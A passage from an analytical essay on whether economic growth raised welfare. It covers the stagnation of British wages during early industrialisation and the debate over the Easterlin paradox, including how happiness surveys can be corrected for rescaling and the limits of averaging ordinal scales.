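| 1840–1900 | +90% | +123% |

During the first phase, which Allen named after Engels, most of the gains went to the owners of capital. Their share of national income rose from about 20% in the late eighteenth century to over 40% by the mid-nineteenth, while labour's share fell from about 60% to about half.

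Allen explains both phases with one model. New machines increased the demand for capital, which raised profits. Capitalists saved and invested part of their profits, but for decades there was too little capital to equip a fast-growing workforce with the new technology. Once investment caught up, wages began to rise with output. When Allen ran the model without population growth, wages no longer stalled.

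Gregory Clark, an optimist, thinks that wages rose faster and output more slowly than Allen estimates, so that workers gained more than anyone. Allen replies that wages pause even in Clark's figures. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts objects instead that labour's share of income changed little, though he accepts that output per worker grew faster than what workers could buy with their earnings. Both can be true because he measures wages separately against the prices of what workers consumed and the prices of what they produced. If bread and rent become dearer relative to cotton cloth, an employer can pay a weaver the same share of what she makes while she can buy less with it. Crafts's objection concerns who captured the gains, and gives no reason to think that workers lived much better.

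Wages also leave out working time and life expectancy. Allen notes that the working year may have lengthened, and a family that earns 12% more by working longer may be no better off. Wrigley and Schofield estimated that life expectancy at birth in England rose from about 35 in the early 1780s to about 40 in the 1820s, then hardly changed until the 1870s. But Szreter and Mooney (1998) estimated that life expectancy in the largest provincial cities fell from about 35 in the 1820s to about 29 in the 1830s.

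Evidence on height doesn't settle the dispute. Floud, Wachter and Gregory found in military records that men born in the second quarter of the nineteenth century were shorter than those born just before them, while others date the decline earlier. Both sides depend on samples of recruits or convicts. If good civilian wages drew taller men away from the army, recruits could get shorter even if the population did not.

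Judged by total welfare, industrialisation very probably went well even during the pause. Britain's population grew from 10.5 million in 1801 to 18.5 million in 1841, so average welfare would have had to fall by about two fifths to lower the total, and there is no sign that it fell by anything like that much. Average welfare was close to level up to 1840, because worse conditions in the cities roughly offset slightly higher wages and longer lives nationally, and it was clearly higher by 1900. How the first generation fared depended on who they were. A man who started work at fifteen in 1800 was fifty-five by 1840, and if he had moved to Manchester he had probably gained little and risked a great deal, while a mill owner of the same age had done very well.

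Of the three cases, this is the closest to a society being transformed while most people's welfare stayed level. This period lasted about two generations, and many workers at the time did not think things were going well. The later rise in wages did not compensate those who had died before it.

### Economic growth and the Easterlin paradox

For the period since 1945, researchers can use surveys that ask people how well their lives are going, for example whether they are "very happy, pretty happy, or not too happy" these days. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin observed that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, but that Americans as a whole had not become steadily happier as the country grew richer. *The Easterlin Paradox* (Easterlin and O'Connor, 2025) describes this as a contradiction between comparisons at one time and comparisons over time.

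The best-known reply is Stevenson and Wolfers's *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being* (2008), which found that happiness rose with national income both across countries and over time within countries. They also argued that the apparently flat trend in Japan, one of Easterlin's main examples, came from changes in the survey's wording. They accepted that the United States was an exception and suggested rising inequality as the reason.

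O'Connor (2026), in *The Easterlin Paradox*, answers that many critics test short-term changes instead of the long-term trend. Happiness falls in recessions and recovers afterwards, so a short series that starts in a recession will show income and happiness rising together. Over longer periods, in data covering up to 123 countries, he and Easterlin found no significant relation between how fast a country's economy grew and how much happier its people became. In Nigeria, income per person more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012, yet average life satisfaction fell.

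O'Connor adds that even by the largest estimate, growth would have to be one percentage point faster for about 100 years to raise average happiness by one point. A century of such growth would make people about 2.7 times as rich as they would otherwise have been. Oparina, Clark and Layard (2024), in *The Easterlin paradox at 50*, used data from over 150 countries for 2009–2019 and found that, other things equal, a person 2.7 times as rich as another scores 0.4 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10. So O'Connor's largest estimate doesn't show that growth does less for countries than extra income does for individuals. The paradox has to rest on the smaller estimates, which researchers can't reliably distinguish from zero, and this is weaker evidence than a demonstration that growth has no effect.

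Researchers still disagree about how economic growth affects well-being. In the Economics Observatory, Oparina and her colleagues write that growth remains vital to well-being in low-income countries, while support networks, health, freedom and trust may matter more in rich ones. O'Connor finds that growth's long-run effect is no larger in poor countries than in rich ones, and objects that analyses of year-to-year data mostly reflect short-run changes.

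Some of the clearest changes in happiness followed changes in a society's structure. Life satisfaction and income rose together in South Africa and Russia. O'Connor treats both countries as likely exceptions to the paradox because South Africa was ending apartheid and Russia was leaving communism. Happiness had probably fallen in many countries when communism collapsed. He also reports that Easterlin concluded that full employment and safety nets raise happiness. These findings fit the separation claim, which allows structure to matter enormously through its effect on people's lives.

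Average happiness can also stay flat while its distribution changes. *The Great Happiness Moderation* (Clark, Flèche and Senik 2012) found that in most countries with growing incomes, fewer people reported being very unhappy and fewer reported being very happy. A utilitarian who takes the answers at face value would see no improvement, but someone who gives priority to the worse off would see one.

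### Three explanations of a flat line

Suppose people in some country rate their lives at 7 on average in both 1960 and 2010, although they have become much richer. They may have adapted, so that a car or a warm house no longer pleases them as it once did. Economists call this the hedonic treadmill. Or people may compare themselves with others, so that a rise in everyone's income makes no one more satisfied. Or they may be more satisfied than before but use the scale more strictly, as a teacher might keep giving 7s while her pupils improve. Economists call this rescaling.

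Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, express the difference in two equations. Let *c* be a person's circumstances, *s* the standards by which she judges them, *h* how satisfied she really is, and *f* the way she turns satisfaction into an answer. Then

hedonic treadmill: answer = *f*(*h*(*c*, *s*)),

rescaling: answer = *f*(*h*(*c*), *s*).

Higher standards make her less satisfied in the first equation, but affect only the number she gives in the second. If standards rise along with circumstances, both equations can produce 7 in both years, so we can't tell from her answers alone which is true.

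This matters a great deal for premise 1. If people have adapted completely, their satisfaction has stayed level, but if they have rescaled their answers, it has risen. Satisfaction may also have stayed level because something such as pollution or declining trust cancelled out the benefits of growth. An objective list theorist who counts health and knowledge can say that welfare has risen even if people have adapted.

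*Scaling the Easterlin Paradox* proposes a way to detect rescaling without relying on memory. If each point on the scale now covers more satisfaction than it used to, major life events should change people's scores by fewer points. But the events themselves may also have changed. Losing a job might lower someone's score by fewer points because she uses the scale differently, or because unemployment benefits have improved.

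### Remembering the past

Prati and Senik use people's memories to correct for rescaling. They assembled American surveys from 1959 to 2008 in which people rated their current lives, and their lives five years earlier, on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life, to 10, the best possible life for them. Ratings of current life were roughly flat within each series of surveys, but people in every survey thought on average that their lives had improved, typically by about 0.7 points in five years.

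In 1959 the average rating was 6.58. In 1964 it was 6.81, but people then rated their lives five years earlier at only 5.92 on average. They could have misremembered, or judged 1959 by a stricter standard. To estimate the part due to memory, Prati and Senik surveyed about 1,600 Americans twice, two weeks apart, assuming that nobody's use of the scale would change much in that time. On average, people remembered their earlier ratings as 0.12 lower than they had been.

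The correction is simplest if 0 on the ladder always represents the same level of satisfaction and only the distance between the steps changes.

1. Add the memory error to the remembered figure: 5.92 + 0.12 = 6.04.
2. Divide what people said in 1959 by the result: 6.58 ÷ 6.04 ≈ 1.09. Each step of the ladder covered about 9% more satisfaction in 1964 than in 1959.
3. Multiply the 1964 rating by that factor: 6.81 × 1.09 ≈ 7.4 on the ladder of 1959.

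Repeating this for every five-year period puts Americans in 2008 at 17.2 on the 1959 ladder, about two and a half times their 1959 level of satisfaction. If the whole ladder moved up instead and its steps stayed the same size, satisfaction roughly doubled, so the paradox disappears in both cases.

The correction can also lower the figures. On average, Ukrainians rated their lives about the same in 2023 as in 2018, before the full-scale Russian invasion, but the corrected index shows a substantial fall.

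These results depend heavily on the assumption that people can remember how satisfied they were. Easterlin thought they remember their old circumstances and judge them by today's standards. A man who remembers sharing a small flat in 1959 might infer that he was less happy then, although he was content at the time. He would give the same answers as someone whose satisfaction had really risen, so the "correction" would create an improvement that never happened. Prati and Senik accept that nobody has conclusively separated the two explanations, and say they are showing what the trend would look like if rescaling were the right explanation.

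They also assume that the average memory error is the same after five years as after two weeks. They support this with an experiment in which 557 people in the UK recalled their income about equally well after one year and after two, but incomes are easier to remember than feelings. Satisfaction still rises if the error is five times as large. Their earlier paper, *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better*, used surveys of more than 60,000 adults in four countries and found that happy people overstate how much their lives have improved, while unhappy people overstate how much theirs have got worse. This is a more serious worry, because if the error depends on how people feel now, it may not stay constant while a country changes.

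I find it easier to believe that some rescaling has happened than that Americans became two and a half times as satisfied. A correction of roughly 10% every five years compounds to a very large one over half a century, and any mistake in it compounds too.

### Whether averages can be ranked at all

Even if everyone remembered perfectly and used the scale in the same way, averaging the answers would be a problem, because we know the order of "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy" but not how far apart they are. Suppose 20%, 50% and 30% of people give these answers in one year, and 10%, 65% and 25% in a later year. If the answers count as 1, 2 and 3, the average rises from 2.1 to 2.15. If "very happy" counts as 5 instead, the average falls from 2.7 to 2.65.

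Bond and Lang (2018), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, set out the conditions for ranking the happiness of two groups without any such assumption. If the survey question has three possible answers, nobody in the happier group can choose the lowest and nobody in the other group can choose the highest. The share of "very happy" people in the happier group must also be at least as large as the share of "pretty happy" people in the other. No real comparison they examined met these conditions.

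Researchers therefore have to assume something about how happiness is distributed. If it follows a bell curve in every year, average happiness in the United States has fallen slightly as income has risen. But the spread of happiness has also fallen, and Bond and Lang show that this allows a different assumed distribution to reverse the result. If there is a long tail of very unhappy people, growth that moves some of them out of the tail can raise the average. To make the relation between income and happiness clearly positive, Bond and Lang had to assume that happiness is somewhat more skewed than American incomes but less skewed than American wealth. Changing the assumed distribution can also move Nigeria from first to last in average happiness among 59 countries.

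Bond and Lang reversed standard findings in nine areas of happiness research using transformations they consider plausible. Prati and Senik, however, cite experiments suggesting that people treat the steps of a scale as roughly equal, at least when it has more than three. These experiments make extreme transformations less plausible for the ladder, but not for the three-answer question behind much of the American evidence.

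We can be fairly confident that total welfare has risen with economic growth since 1945, but we can't be as confident about average welfare. The population of the United States rose by about 70% between 1959 and 2008, so total welfare there rose too unless the average fell by at least two fifths. The average stayed level if we take people's survey answers at face value, and rose a lot if people now hold their lives to a higher standard when they answer. It may even be impossible to say whether the average rose or fell without further assumptions. The best evidence about those who lived through the change is that Americans kept saying their lives were better than five years before. If we believe them, growth went well for its first generation, but Easterlin doubted these memories.

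### What better records could not settle

Even if better records showed that the average Briton was exactly as well off in 1840 as in 1780, we would still have to decide whether that was good enough. The answer depends on whether we compare life in 1840 with life in 1780 or with what sixty years of rising output could have provided.

History also can't test the separation claim directly, because changes in who governs and who works nearly always change people's lives too. South Africans reported greater life satisfaction as apartheid ended. Even if their reported satisfaction had not changed, a welfarist could have argued that the surveys missed a real improvement in their lives.
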